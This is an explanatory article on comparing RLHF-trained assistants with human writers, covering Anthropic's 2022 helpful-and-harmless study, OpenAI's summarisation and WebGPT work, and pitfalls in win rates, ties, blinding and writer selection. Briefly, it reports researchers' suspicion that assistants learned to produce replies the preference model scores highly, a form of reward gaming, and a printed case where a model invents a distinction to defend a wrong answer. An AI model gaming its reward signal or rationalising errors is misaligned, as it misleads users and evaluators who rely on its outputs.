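# Comparing RLHF assistants with human writers on helpfulness and harmlessness: methods and pitfalls

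## What is compared, and why people serve as the yardstick

An AI assistant is a language model that developers have adapted to answer questions and carry out written requests. A language model is a program that produces text a word or part of a word at a time. Developers usually do part of the adapting with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They show people pairs of answers, record which answer in each pair people prefer, and adjust the model to produce more answers like the preferred ones. To evaluate the assistant, researchers sometimes ask a rater to compare its answer with one a person wrote for the same request and say which is better. The rater may be an expert, an ordinary user or a crowdworker (someone hired online, usually without specialist training).

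The best-known comparison of this kind comes from Anthropic. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) reported that crowdworkers preferred Anthropic's assistant to hired professional writers 56% of the time. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) had already used this design, scoring OpenAI's summarising models by how often people preferred a model's summary of a Reddit post to the post author's own. A fairly small RLHF model won 61% of the time, while a model ten times its size that had only learned to imitate human summaries won 43%.

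### From raw model to assistant

After its first round of training, a language model only continues text. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives the example of prompting a raw version of Llama 3.1, a large model from Meta, with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model gives George W. Bush's name, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and the calendar. Tülu 3, a model trained with RLHF and related methods, answers the same prompt in two sentences.

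The standard way to get from one to the other has three steps. Developers first teach the model to answer questions, normally by training it on sample questions with good answers. Anthropic took a shortcut, described in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021). Its researchers wrote 14 fictional conversations with a well-behaved assistant, about 4,600 words in all, and trained a model to act as though those conversations always preceded the user's question. The 2022 assistant started from such a model.

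Next, people choose. Anthropic's crowdworkers chatted with a model through a web page, and at each turn they saw two possible replies, picked one, and carried on from there. The company gathered roughly 118,000 choices about helpfulness this way and 44,000 about harm. From such choices developers train a preference model (many authors call it a reward model), which is a language model altered so that it reads a reply and puts out a single number, r. The difference between two numbers gives the predicted chance that a person would prefer reply A to reply B:

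P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

When two responses have equal scores, each has a predicted 50% chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring response's chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these predictions fit the choices people made. Only the differences between scores matter, so adding 100 to every score would change nothing, and no particular score means "good".

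In the last step, the assistant writes replies to many prompts, the preference model scores them in place of people, and a learning algorithm makes high-scoring replies more likely. Bai and colleagues used 137,000 prompts from their crowdworkers' conversations and another 369,000 written by a language model. Developers commonly subtract a penalty from the score when the assistant's behavior moves far from where it started. Stiennon and colleagues explain that this keeps the replies close to the kind of text the preference model was trained on, where its scores are somewhat reliable.

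By 2026, RLHF had become one of several training stages. Lambert places it beside training on sample answers and a newer method that rewards the model for solving problems with checkable solutions, as in mathematics. He credits preference training largely with the model's style and with tastes that are hard to quantify. When raters compare an assistant with human writers, they judge it by the same kind of choice that its developers used to train it.

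### What "helpful" and "harmless" meant

Anthropic's researchers took the terms "helpful" and "harmless" from their own earlier work, in which Askell and colleagues proposed that an assistant should be helpful, honest and harmless. They kept their descriptions of these qualities deliberately brief. A helpful assistant makes a clear and concise attempt at the task, asks for details it lacks, and steers the user away from a bad plan, such as building a website in assembly language. A harmless assistant avoids offensive or discriminatory language, politely refuses to help with dangerous acts, and takes care when giving sensitive advice. Askell and colleagues acknowledged that all of these criteria are partly subjective, that ideas of harm vary across people and cultures, and that helping one person can mean harming another.

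Bai and colleagues wanted to test training techniques, so they mostly let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit. What the words meant in practice therefore depends on two tasks. In the helpfulness task, crowdworkers asked for help with anything that can be done in text and picked the more helpful and honest reply. In the harmlessness task, they wrote adversarial prompts, meant to make the assistant fail or cause harm (a request to plan a bank robbery, for example), and picked the *more harmful* reply. The researchers treated that reply as the loser, so a "harmless" reply in this data is whichever of the two the crowdworker did not pick as more harmful. Anthropic trained one assistant on both sets of choices, the HH model, and another on the helpfulness choices alone, the helpful-only model.

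"As they saw fit" slightly overstates the crowdworkers' freedom, because they had written instructions. The longer version told them to look for the help that a friend or a subject expert would give, to be suspicious of invented facts and websites, and to expect a polite refusal of anything highly inappropriate. In one worked example, a user asks the price of flights from Dallas to Atlanta. "$317" counts as a terrible answer because the assistant has no access to fares, while an answer that admits this and gives a rough estimate is praised. The helpfulness label therefore already included a good deal of honesty and a little harmlessness, and each crowdworker decided alone how much weight to give them.

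### Questions without an answer key

Some requests don't need human raters. Lambert contrasts asking who is president of the United States, which anyone can look up, with a request he gave two assistants in February 2025 for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish. Both wrote competent verses about a fish content with its bowl, and there is nowhere to look up which one is right. Much of what people want from an assistant, such as advice, explanations or a tactful letter, is more like the poem than the factual question.

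Researchers long worked around this by treating a human-written text as the correct answer anyway. ROUGE, a common automatic measure for summaries, counts the words and phrases a summary shares with a human-written one. Stiennon and colleagues cite several studies in which ROUGE scores matched human judgement poorly, and in their own experiments people preferred summaries optimised for the preference model's score to those optimised for ROUGE. *A Survey of Automatic Evaluation Methods on Text, Visual and Speech Generations* (2025) notes that a few reference answers cannot cover the range of acceptable replies to an open-ended request, so a good reply in different words scores badly. Reference answers are also expensive to produce, and *Reference-free Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (Ito, van Deemter and Suzuki, 2025) points out that they are hard to create for conversation.

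The remaining option is to ask people. In *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) describe human evaluation as still the gold standard for long texts, but one that fewer researchers use. They found that the share of papers on generating long texts that used human evaluation fell from about 61% in 2023 to 43% in 2025 at the main computational linguistics conferences, while the use of AI models as judges appeared to be growing.

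When people do the judging, the human text changes from an answer key into a competing response that the model can beat. *Preference learning made easy* (2025) argues that the only evaluation based on preference data alone is a win rate, the share of comparisons that one side wins, and a win rate is always relative to a chosen comparison text. An assistant that beats last year's version 70% of the time has improved, but both versions may be very bad. Preference-model scores also have no natural zero, so Stiennon and colleagues shifted the scale to make the human-written summaries average 0.

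A human reference is a human-written answer that raters compare with the model's. It gives a 50% win rate a meaning outside the laboratory, because raters then pick the model as often as they pick the person. What that result shows depends on who the person is. In a related field, *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests of AI models, asks developers to state how many people took the human baseline test, what qualifications they had, how the developers recruited them and under what conditions they worked. It asks developers who have no human baseline to explain why one would be inappropriate or unfeasible. Researchers who claim that an assistant writes as well as a person should report the same details about their human writers.

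### The procedure, with an invented example

Studies differ in their details, but the standard comparison is a chain of six steps.

1. Choose the prompts. They may come from real users, from crowdworkers or from the writers who will answer them.
2. Obtain the human text, by paying people to write it or by collecting answers that already exist.
3. Sample the model. It can give a different answer each time, so the researchers must decide whether to take the first one or select from several, and by what rule.
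4. Hide the sources, which researchers call blinding, and shuffle which answer appears first.
5. Collect the choices. This means settling who the raters are and what question they answer: which reply is "better", "more helpful" or something narrower.
6. Compute the win rate.

In an invented example, a user writes, "My sourdough came out flat and dense. What did I do wrong?" A hired writer replies, "Most likely the dough hadn't risen enough. Next time wait until it has grown by about half and wobbles when you shake the bowl. How warm is your kitchen?" The model replies, "Flat, dense sourdough usually comes from a weak starter or too short a rise. Check that your starter doubles within six hours of feeding, let the dough grow by half, and weigh your flour instead of using cups. Don't be discouraged, it happens to everyone!" Raters see the two replies as A and B, and they can reasonably disagree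 about which is better. One rater picks the model's because it covers more ground, while another picks the writer's because it commits to a cause and asks a sensible question.

Some researchers use another AI model for part of the judging, though the final calculation is the same as with human judges. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Versus Human-Authored Responses in Role-Play Dialogues* (2025) used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, after checking that its choices agreed with people's. At each point in a conversation, Gemini was given the human-written and model-written replies in random order and chose between them fifty times.

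The win rate also depends on how ties are counted. If 100 raters judge the sourdough pair, and 48 prefer the model's reply, 37 prefer the writer's and 15 see no difference, the model has won 48% of all comparisons, or 56% of those that had a winner. *LongWriter-Zero* (2025), a paper on a model for writing very long texts, counts each tie as half a win, which here would give 55.5%. Its human raters tended to declare a tie when the differences were subtle, so the rule for ties matters most when the two sides are close.

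The weight given to each comparison can also affect the result. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026) compares notes that people and a language model wrote to correct or add context to posts on the social network X. It paired model and human notes on the same post and compared their helpfulness scores, which X derives from its users' ratings. The model won 52.3% of the 1,020 pairs. Some posts had many more pairs than others, and when every post counted equally, the model's share fell to 46.4%. Chance could explain why either figure differs from 50%, but a careless reader could have reported a narrow win or a narrow loss from the same notes.

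Readers of published studies often cannot reconstruct how the human evaluation was designed. Mei and colleagues reviewed 284 papers by hand and gave credit for any information on a given point, however thin. Even so, only around half of the papers included the evaluation guidelines or justified the qualities being evaluated.

### Three claims that hang on one number

If the model comes out ahead in a large version of the sourdough test, with hundreds of prompts, people may take the result to support any of three claims: that the raters preferred the model's text, that the model's text was better, or that the model can do the writer's job. Each claim needs evidence that the previous one did not, which is easy to overlook.

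The claim that raters liked one source's answers more is the closest to what the experiment measures. It applies only to the raters, prompts and writers tested, and it needs enough comparisons to rule out chance, but it doesn't require a theory of what makes a good answer.

Raters' preferences show that one text is better than another only if what raters like tracks quality, and sometimes it does not. Stiennon and colleagues designed their study partly in reaction to an earlier project, in which the raters thought highly of the model's summaries and the researchers thought them fairly poor. The raters had been judging something other than what the researchers cared about. In the sourdough case, a rater who has never baked cannot tell whether six hours is a sensible test of a starter. If the figure were wrong, the rater might like the reply anyway, and the baker would get another flat loaf.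 Lambert points out that in training data, the chosen answer is only better than the one beside it, and both may be incorrect. How far liking differs from quality depends on the prompt. For a goldfish poem, the difference may be small, because quality may mostly consist of what attentive readers like.

Comparing single replies is not enough to establish whether a model can do a writer's job. Someone who advises home bakers for a living can ask for a photograph, notice that the tenth caller this week has bought the same brand of flour, and call back to correct a mistake. A comparison of single replies removes these opportunities for both the writer and the model. It can also underrate the model, which might lose most comparisons on polish but do the job well enough for an employer who cares about speed and price. To learn whether the model can do the job, researchers would have to give it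 whole tasks, with the tools and information a writer would have, and have someone check the results of the advice.

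## Anthropic's 2022 comparison with professional writers

Anthropic's 56% comes from a side experiment. Bai and colleagues spent most of their paper on how to train an assistant from people's choices, and their abstract mentions the comparison with human writers only among the work they did alongside their main results. They describe the comparison's method in two paragraphs, and nearly every step affects what the 56% means.

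### How Anthropic set it up

Anthropic hired the writers on Upwork, a freelancing website, where it looked for people with positive reviews and a record of successful writing work. The writers were a separate group from the crowdworkers who chatted with its models, some of whom it had also found on Upwork.

The writers saw a few examples and then wrote conversations between a person and an assistant, which Anthropic asked them to make "fairly ideal". Each writer wrote both the user's questions and the assistant's replies. Unlike an assistant in ordinary use, the writers could choose the questions, and they had an obvious reason to choose ones they could answer in a few sentences.

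The researchers then cut the assistant's last reply from each conversation and had their models write a replacement. In conversations with several turns, the assistant's earlier replies were still the writer's. In one, the user asks where the word "gaol" comes from, and the assistant asks whether the user means "gaol" or "goal". The model had to continue from that rather unhelpful question, which it might never have asked.

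The comparison used Anthropic's latest versions of two models, the HH model and the helpful-only model. Anthropic had trained both partly on crowdworkers' choices between replies from recent models, which it updated about once a week. During training, replies could be at most 128 tokens (words or parts of words), or roughly a hundred words, so both models were trained for short answers.

For every prompt, each model generated 17 replies. The preference model trained on both helpfulness and harm comparisons ranked them, and the researchers kept the middle one, the ninth. They chose many of the published sample replies the same way, so that readers would not suspect them of showing only the best. The middle reply is more representative than the best of 17 would be, but choosing it also leaves out the model's worst replies.

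Finally, crowdworkers ranked three replies to each prompt, one from the writer and one from each model. Each ranking contained several comparisons. For example, a ranking with the HH model first, the writer second and the helpful-only model third included a win for the HH model over the writer and a win for the writer over the helpful-only model.

The rankers came from the pool of crowdworkers whose choices had trained both models, but their task differed from their usual one. In Anthropic's regular tests, crowdworkers chose between two models' replies to their own messages and could see a turn later whether the chosen reply moved the conversation forward. In the comparison with writers, they ranked finished replies to questions someone else had made up.

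### The percentages and the band

Crowdworkers preferred the HH model's reply to the writer's 56% of the time (the paper's introduction gives about 57%) and the helpful-only model's reply 51% of the time. Bai and colleagues concluded that both models performed about as well as the writers, with crowdworkers slightly preferring the models. Anthropic's preference model also usually scored the assistants' replies higher than the writers', but the researchers suspected that the assistants had simply learned to produce replies that it scored highly.

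They also wanted to place the writers on the chart that opens the paper, which ranks Anthropic's models by Elo score. Elo is a rating system from chess in which a gap of 400 points means odds of ten to one. If one side wins a share p of its comparisons, its lead in points is

lead = 400 × log₁₀(p / (1 − p))

A 56% win rate corresponds to a lead of about 42 points, and 51% to about 7. This would place the writers 42 points below the HH model and 7 points below the helpful-only model, putting the HH model 35 points above the helpful-only one. But when crowdworkers compared the two models on helpfulness alone, in their own conversations, they preferred the helpful-only model, so no single position on the chart for the writers fits both sets of results.

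The researchers assumed that the writers' prompts differed from crowdworkers' usual conversations. They kept the two models where the regular tests had placed them and drew the writers as a wide horizontal band. The band's width reflects a conflict between two sets of measurements, and it would not shrink if more crowdworkers ranked the same replies. A reader could easily mistake it for a margin of error.

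Bai and colleagues give no margin of error for the experiment. Readers can't calculate one, because the paper doesn't report how many writers took part, how many conversations they wrote or how many rankings the crowdworkers made. A result of 56% would be quite compatible with a true rate of 50% if it came from 100 independent comparisons, but not if it came from several thousand. The paper also doesn't report what the writers earned. *SQuALITY* (2022), which describes a collection of human-written summaries of long documents, also used writers hired on Upwork and gives more detail about them. It reports 11 Upwork writers and 7 undergraduates. Its researchers held paid interviews with a trial task, hired the top third of the Upwork candidates and paid them $13 for each piece of writing.

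The two percentages also don't show how often crowdworkers ranked the writer's reply first of the three. The writers beat the HH model 44% of the time, so they came first at most 44% of the time, but any lower figure is possible. That figure would matter to someone who cares about the best available answer rather than the average comparison between two sources.

### One ranking for two qualities

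Bai and colleagues describe a single ranking of the replies, with no separate votes on helpfulness and harmlessness, and they do not say what the crowdworkers were to rank by. Although Anthropic called its assistant helpful and harmless, the 56% therefore cannot show that it equalled professional writers in both qualities.

A single ranking can hide a large difference in helpfulness or harmlessness. Suppose 90 of 100 prompts are everyday requests and 10 invite the assistant to do something dangerous. One model beats the writers on 50 of the everyday prompts and 6 of the dangerous ones, and another beats them on 55 and 1, respectively. Both models win 56% of the time, but the first is the better one to release because it wins on far more of the dangerous prompts.

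Anthropic's comparison probably included few dangerous prompts. The researchers describe the writers' prompts as "not very adversarial", and the three they print concern a shopping anecdote, oil drilling and an old spelling. If neither reply could hurt anybody, ranking the two doesn't measure harmlessness. The 56% therefore probably reflects mostly helpfulness, on prompts where a writer and a model were both likely to behave well.

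The HH model, which had learned from choices about harm, did five points better against the writers than the other model did. The researchers attributed this gap to the unusual prompts, and it could also come from tone or anything else the extra training changed, so it can't be taken as a measure of harmlessness. To claim parity on harmlessness, Anthropic would have needed writers to answer prompts designed to elicit harmful responses, and crowdworkers to judge those answers specifically for harm.

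### Three of the conversations

Bai and colleagues print three of the writers' prompts, each with replies from the writer and the HH model. These examples give readers a sense of what crowdworkers were choosing between. Readers can't use them to judge how often the writers did well or badly, because Bai and colleagues chose them as illustrations and do not report how crowdworkers ranked them.

In the first, the user asks the assistant to check a short text for mistakes. The text describes a trip "to shop" for water, "banananas", eggs and milk, which took an extra hour "out off my day". The writer returns only a corrected version. The model's corrected version is almost identical, but the model also explains its changes, and the explanation is partly wrong. It lists a confusion between "shop" and "shoppe", when the user had only left out "the" before "shop". It also lists missing auxiliary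 verbs, though none were missing, and misquotes the user's misspelling of "bananas".

The writer's reply was correct and took little effort. But the user had asked for a check and would have welcomed some explanation of the mistakes, so a crowdworker might well have marked the writer down for leaving it out. Another might have compared the model's unreliable explanation with the original text and noticed its errors, but a hurried crowdworker could see a tidy list and a friendly closing line and move on.

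The writer does less well in the fracking conversation. The user asks to hear all about fracking, or oil drilling generally, and says they aren't sure how it works but have heard that it harms the environment and creates jobs. In a 37-word reply, the writer starts with "I don't know exactly how it works", then says that fracking causes pollution and earthquakes. The writer adds that the jobs often put workers in danger, because 16% of fracking sites have had oil spills and other accidents. Bai and colleagues call the statistic arguably a bit misleading, presumably by accident. Because it combines spills with other accidents, it is weak evidence of how often workers are in danger.

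The model's reply describes fracking as injecting water and chemicals into the ground at high pressure to release oil. It mentions jobs, lists groundwater contamination, air pollution and methane emissions as concerns, and summarizes each side's arguments. The reply is not especially well written. It makes the point about environmental damage three times in 86 words and omits natural gas, which companies also extract by fracking. But it answers the question, and the researchers thought it might simply be the better reply.

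The writer's reply is especially odd because the same writer had also written the question. Anthropic had asked for a near-ideal conversation, and this writer invented a user who wanted to know how fracking works and an assistant who didn't know. The writer could have looked up the answer in ten minutes. If a model beats this reply, the result reflects the writer's effort on one occasion more than what professional writers can do. A few more conversations like this one could account for a large part of a lead as small as 56 to 44.

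The writer took far more care over "gaol". The writer calls the word a variant of "jail", notes that experts disagree about its origin, and traces the initial "g" to Medieval Latin "gabiola" and Old French "gayole". According to the writer, the spelling lost ground in the mid-19th century but survives in legal documents in Australia and Canada. The model's reply has a similar outline. In it, the word comes from Old French "gaolie" and Medieval Latin "gaolium", meaning a prison cell or cage, was the common British term until the 19th century, and is still occasionally used for low-security prisons or detention centers.

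Both replies sound learned, so a reader needs a reference work to judge which is accurate. Encyclopedia Britannica's *Gaol* (1911) supports the writer's derivation. It gives "gabiola" as the Latin source of both spellings and "gaiole" or "gayolle" as the Norman French form behind "gaol". Grammarphobia's *jail gaol* (2013), a post on a language blog, cites the Oxford English Dictionary for Norman French "gaiole" or "gaole", and a dictionary of word origins for a Latin word meaning "little cage". The model was therefore about right on the meaning, but its "gaolie" and "gaolium" appear in neither account.

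The writer made a mistake too. In 1911, decades after the supposed decline, Encyclopedia Britannica described "gaol" as still common in English and in official use. The model's date is wrong for the same reason. The writer's reply is still more accurate than the model's, but crowdworkers could not have known that, or spotted the writer's mistake, just by reading the two replies. Bai and colleagues thought most readers would struggle to spot the model's mistakes without looking them up, and they did not expect their crowdworkers to do much fact-checking.

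The quality of the writers' work varied across the three conversations. One writer did the minimum competently, one did a poor job and one did some research. An average over many such replies describes the work Anthropic paid for in this hiring round.

### The researchers' own doubts

Bai and colleagues advised caution in interpreting the comparison because many of the prompts struck them as "softball questions", which a model can easily answer well. They gave the fracking prompt as an example because it is common, vague and open-ended. A language model was trained on many introductions to fracking, and a vague request lets it use whichever parts it has learned best.

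The researchers had spent tens or hundreds of hours with their models and thought they could write many prompts on which people would be more likely to win. In an example they printed, a researcher asked whether five is greater than seven, and the model said it was. When the researcher pointed out that seven is five plus two, the model agreed that this was correct as addition, said it was judging the two numbers "in isolation", and finally said that five is generally considered the smaller. Any of the hired writers would have answered correctly the first time. One example is little evidence of how often the model failed, but it does show that a different choice of prompts could have changed the 56% substantially.

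The researchers also doubted that many of the writers' conversations were realistic, because a person seemed unlikely to get much practical value from asking an assistant for that kind of help. This concern is separate from the one about easy questions, since a prompt's difficulty doesn't determine its usefulness. A win on a pointless prompt is poor evidence of whether anyone should use the assistant.

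The paper also includes requests closer to real work, which the model handles less well. In one, a researcher asked it to write to a job candidate who had interviewed as a junior software engineer. Anthropic had liked her research ideas so much that it wanted to offer her the lead of a new team instead. The model wrote a pleasant email offering her the leadership post but never explained that this replaced the job she had applied for, which would have confused a recipient. The researchers remarked that the model could have captured the situation much better.

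Another researcher wanted help with a program running on Kubernetes, software that manages programs across many computers. The program was supposed to shut down cleanly when it received a certain signal, but the signal never seemed to arrive. The model guessed that Kubernetes was not passing the signal on. When the researcher objected that sending the signal is explicitly documented Kubernetes behavior, the model stuck to its guess and invented a distinction to explain the documentation away. Kubernetes does send the signal, and a knowledgeable colleague would probably have asked how the program was being started, since a script that launches a program can fail to pass on signals meant for it. The model's mistake would have wasted the researcher's time, and its polite closing offer to find documentation links would not have helped, because it had no internet access.

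Based on this kind of experience, Bai and colleagues expected their models to be much less useful than a sophisticated human assistant working over chat, even one who, like the models, had no internet access. They did not test this, but their informed guess deserves some weight because it runs against their interests as the models' developers, and they could have reported the 56% without it.

Some features of the design worked against the models, which the caveats do not mention. The writers chose the topics and could stick to what they knew, while the models had to continue conversations somebody else had begun. Anthropic also kept a middling reply when its preference model could have picked the best of the 17, and crowdworkers in separate tests had preferred replies chosen that way. Easy prompts and the occasional careless writer helped the models, and nobody knows the net effect. The 56%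 could understate what Anthropic's system could do on these prompts and still greatly overstate how well it compared with a good human assistant.

### Later assistants

The models in this experiment are now outdated. Anthropic published its paper in April 2022, seven months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and assistants have since matched or beaten human text on tasks more demanding than the writers' prompts. *Evaluating the Performance of LLMs in Drafting NIH Data Management Plans* (2026) tested them on the plans for storing and sharing data that American researchers must write when they apply for funding from the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Twenty-one experts rated plans written by people, a GPT model and a Llama model. They rated the GPT plans significantly higher than the human ones and found no significant difference between the human and Llama plans. Only 3 of the 21 correctly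 identified the GPT plan they were given as machine-written.

That is a better test than a question about fracking, because the document has a real use and the raters knew the field. The human-written plans, which the NIH provided, were still not a very strong baseline, since only 9 of the 21 experts were satisfied with them.

Judgments of writing quality can depend on who the readers are. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) compared literary passages by expert writers with passages by AI models. When the models worked only from a prompt, 28 readers with graduate training in writing strongly preferred the human passages on writing quality, with odds of roughly eight to one. The 516 college-educated general readers favored the AI passages on quality. Models with further training on books, which the title refers to, did better. Anthropic asked only its crowdworkers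 in 2022, so its results don't show whether readers with training in writing would have preferred its assistant's work to that of the writers it hired.

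## Who writes the human answers, and under what conditions

Anthropic paid people to write its human answers. Researchers can also use text that people wrote for another purpose, such as Reddit posts or news articles. This costs almost nothing, but the writers didn't know that raters would judge their text, or by what criteria.

### Summaries for other readers

Stiennon and colleagues used text of this kind for their 61% result. Their human references were the short "TL;DR" (too long; didn't read) summaries that people often add to their own long Reddit posts. That result came from a model with 1.3 billion parameters, the numbers set during training. A model with 6.7 billion beat the human summaries about 65% of the time, even after the researchers corrected for the greater length of its summaries.

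Reddit authors set a low standard for this task. Raters judged how well a summary would convey the post to someone who couldn't read it, whereas a Reddit author writes for people who can read the whole post. Nobody paid the authors or checked their work, though the researchers removed some of the worst summaries, including very short ones, which they found were usually poor. Raters still gave top marks to only 23% of the authors' summaries, compared with 45% of the larger model's.

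In one post the researchers print, a 20-year-old man asks for tips for a beach trip with a girl. He has had a girlfriend before, for three years, but has never been on a date. His own summary calls the trip a first date after three years in a relationship, which a stranger would take to mean his first since a breakup. The model's summary makes clear that it is his first ever. The man knew what he meant, so he had little reason to notice the ambiguity.

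The researchers also tested summaries of news articles from CNN/DailyMail, a widely used dataset whose reference summaries are the bullet-point highlights that the two news sites ran with their articles. On a seven-point scale, raters gave the highlights an average of 5.54 and the first three sentences of the article, copied unchanged, 6.23. Most of the gap came from length, because the three sentences were about 50% longer. Correcting for this cut their score to 5.68, so copying the first three sentences still did at least as well as the human-written highlights.

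To check whether the raters had made a mistake, the researchers examined 143 of the judgments. In 20 of them, the rater had preferred the opening sentences by three points or more. Thirteen of those 20 reference summaries left out a key point, and the researchers noted that highlights are often written for readers who have seen the headline, which the dataset omits. Ten of the 20 contained information that was not in the article. The highlights may have served the sites' readers well, but they were poor summaries of the text the raters saw, so a model could beat them and still be no better than the copying rule.

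### One model, two win rates

The clearest evidence that the choice of human text matters comes from WebGPT, a version of the language model GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to search the web through a text-only browser and answer questions with citations. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on questions from "Explain Like I'm Five" (ELI5), a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. OpenAI also paid people to answer such questions with the same browser, and called them demonstrators because the model learned partly by imitating them.

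Raters preferred the best WebGPT model's answers to the demonstrators' answers 56% of the time (the match with Anthropic's figure is a coincidence). A different group of raters preferred the model's answers to the highest-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time. Ties count as half a win in both figures.

One randomly chosen question asked why people decided that certain words were "bad". The top Reddit answer only recommends a podcast about swearing and says that curse words and swear words are different things. The demonstrator wrote several paragraphs, with sources, about obscenity law and the history of two slurs. The demonstrator's answer says little about ordinary swearing and repeats a dictionary website's implausible claim that one racist comparison goes back "hundreds of centuries". But it does try to answer the question, so it is harder for a model to beat than the Reddit answer.

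Nakano and colleagues considered the 56% result against demonstrators more meaningful than the 69% result against Reddit answers, for four reasons. One was that the demonstrator comparison was easier to fact-check. WebGPT and the demonstrators both cited sources, so raters could check whether a quoted passage supported a claim. Reddit answers usually have no citations, and checking them can take expertise even with a search engine.

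The researchers also thought the comparison with demonstrators was more objective. Its raters followed a detailed procedure that took about ten minutes per pair, and the demonstrators had worked to very similar criteria. For the Reddit comparison, OpenAI wanted judgments closer to those of ordinary users, so it hired new raters and gave them minimal instructions. This made it harder to know why they preferred one answer.

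Blinding was also weaker in the Reddit comparison. The researchers removed WebGPT's citations, but its style still differed from a Reddit user's, whereas the demonstrators wrote in a style similar to WebGPT's. Some Reddit answers also contained links, which raters were told not to follow, and this may have counted against those answers.

The remaining reason was that people go to ELI5 for original, simplified explanations rather than something they could look up, and OpenAI did not want raters to judge answers by those criteria. Many ELI5 questions also attract only a few low-effort answers.

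These are good reasons to prefer the 56%, but they also mean that the 13-point gap can't be attributed entirely to the human text, because the raters, their instructions and the citations also changed. If the human text were the only cause, the Elo formula would imply that the demonstrators' answers would beat the Reddit answers about 64% of the time. Nakano and colleagues did not report a direct comparison, which would have been the obvious way to check this.

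### WebGPT against unnamed writers

Two years later, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023), mostly from Tsinghua University, compared WebGPT with human answers again in *WebGLM*, while testing their own question-answering system of the same name. They took 200 questions from the website where OpenAI displayed WebGPT's answers. For each question, they shuffled one human answer in with answers from four AI systems, removed the citation marks, and asked evaluators to rank all five by quality. WebGPT beat the human answer 45% of the time, and WebGLM beat it 43% of the time.

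Comparing this 45% with OpenAI's 56% requires knowing who wrote the human answers. Liu and colleagues describe the human text only as "an answer written by humans" and print two examples. One explains in 42 words that a video seems to go by faster the second time because the brain recalls what it has already seen and so takes it in faster. The other, on whether black pixels save power, is 89 words of slightly awkward English. Neither is much like the long, detailed answer that OpenAI printed from a demonstrator, so the writers were probably different people working under different conditions, though two examples are too few to be sure.

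The lower figure therefore doesn't show that these writers were better than OpenAI's demonstrators. The evaluators were also different, and they ranked five answers without the citations that WebGPT had learned to provide. The 45% may be accurate, but readers can't tell what standard WebGPT fell short of.

### What to report about the writers

A short list of questions would have prevented the confusion.

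1. How skilled are the writers at this particular task? Good reviews on Upwork didn't ensure that Anthropic's writers knew anything about fracking. OpenAI's demonstrators generally had a degree and had passed a paid trial. For GDPval, a later test of workplace tasks, OpenAI used experienced professionals.
2. What did they earn, and did the researchers pay by the hour or by the piece? Payment by the piece rewards speed. OpenAI paid its demonstrators by the hour.
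3. How long did they spend? The demonstrators took about 15 minutes per answer on average, including their research.
4. What tools did they have? The WebGPT browser showed no pictures and left out links to Reddit and Quora.
5. What did the researchers ask them to write, and did the raters judge by the same criteria?
6. Did they have a length limit, and did the model have the same one?
7. How many people wrote the answers, and did anyone pick the best? Five of OpenAI's 56 contractors supplied about half of its data, counting answers and ratings together.

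The right writers and conditions depend on the claim. A publisher deciding whether to replace its freelancers should test the model against those freelancers, with their usual pay and deadlines. If the claim is that a model explains things better than people can, the comparison should be with experts who have plenty of time and whatever tools they like.

OpenAI instead gave the demonstrators the same tools as the model. This makes the comparison fair but limits what the people can do. Nakano and colleagues describe the 56% as showing human-level use of the text-based browser, which is a narrower claim than human-level question answering. The same demonstrators might have written better answers with an ordinary browser.

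### A single draft against the best of 64

The version of WebGPT that won 56% of the time wrote 64 answers to each question. A preference model scored them all, and raters saw only the one with the highest score. The human side of each comparison was a single demonstrator's answer. (Anthropic, by contrast, kept the middle one of 17 replies.)

Selecting the best of 64 answers made a large difference. Raters preferred the best of 64 to a single answer from the same model 68% of the time, a lead of about 131 Elo points. The best of 64 led the demonstrators by 42 points, so a single answer would be about 89 points behind them and beat them about 37% of the time. This estimate is rough because it assumes that all three sources fit on one scale, and Anthropic's writers and models did not. But it suggests that OpenAI would have reported a clear loss without the selection.

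Choosing the best of 64 drafts is fair if users also get the best of 64, since the selection is then part of the system. People also discard and revise sentences as they write. However, the preference model had learned from about 16,000 choices by OpenAI's contractors, so it selected answers to suit the tastes of people much like the raters. The demonstrators had written criteria but no comparable way to predict which of several drafts raters would like. A more even test would have several people answer each question, then use an editor or the same preference model to choose among their answers.

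Choosing the best of several answers helps only if some of them are good. WebGPT beat the top-voted Reddit answers to ELI5 questions more often than it beat the demonstrators' answers, even though the demonstrators' answers had not been selected from several.

### When the human writer uses AI

OpenAI and Anthropic collected their human answers before ChatGPT existed. Researchers who hire writers now can't assume that a person wrote the text they receive.

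Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowdworkers, 44 had noticed AI-written ones. This is a share of researchers, not of texts. It leaves out undetected cases, and researchers who worry about the problem were probably more likely to respond. Nine of the 155 said they had used AI to fill in parts of the survey, which did not prohibit it.

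Estimates of how many workers use AI, or how many texts are written with it, vary widely. Janet Xu, Simone Zhang and AJ Alvero surveyed around 800 people about their use of AI in research studies. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, nearly a third of the participants from Prolific, a website that recruits people for paid studies, had used AI for some of their survey work. But Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a study that flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 survey responses from 12 companies as probably not written by a person, and about 16% of 400 responses from a thirteenth company.

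These findings are compatible, because someone who has used AI once counts in the first survey even if they wrote all their other answers themselves. The low figure deserves some caution, because Prolific funded the study and built the detection tool, and it has an interest in showing that online participants are real. Researchers can't use either figure to predict how often writers will use AI when they have to produce a careful answer of several paragraphs, which gives them more reason to use it than a survey question does. The thirteenth company's result suggests that the rate also depends heavily on where the researcher finds the writers.

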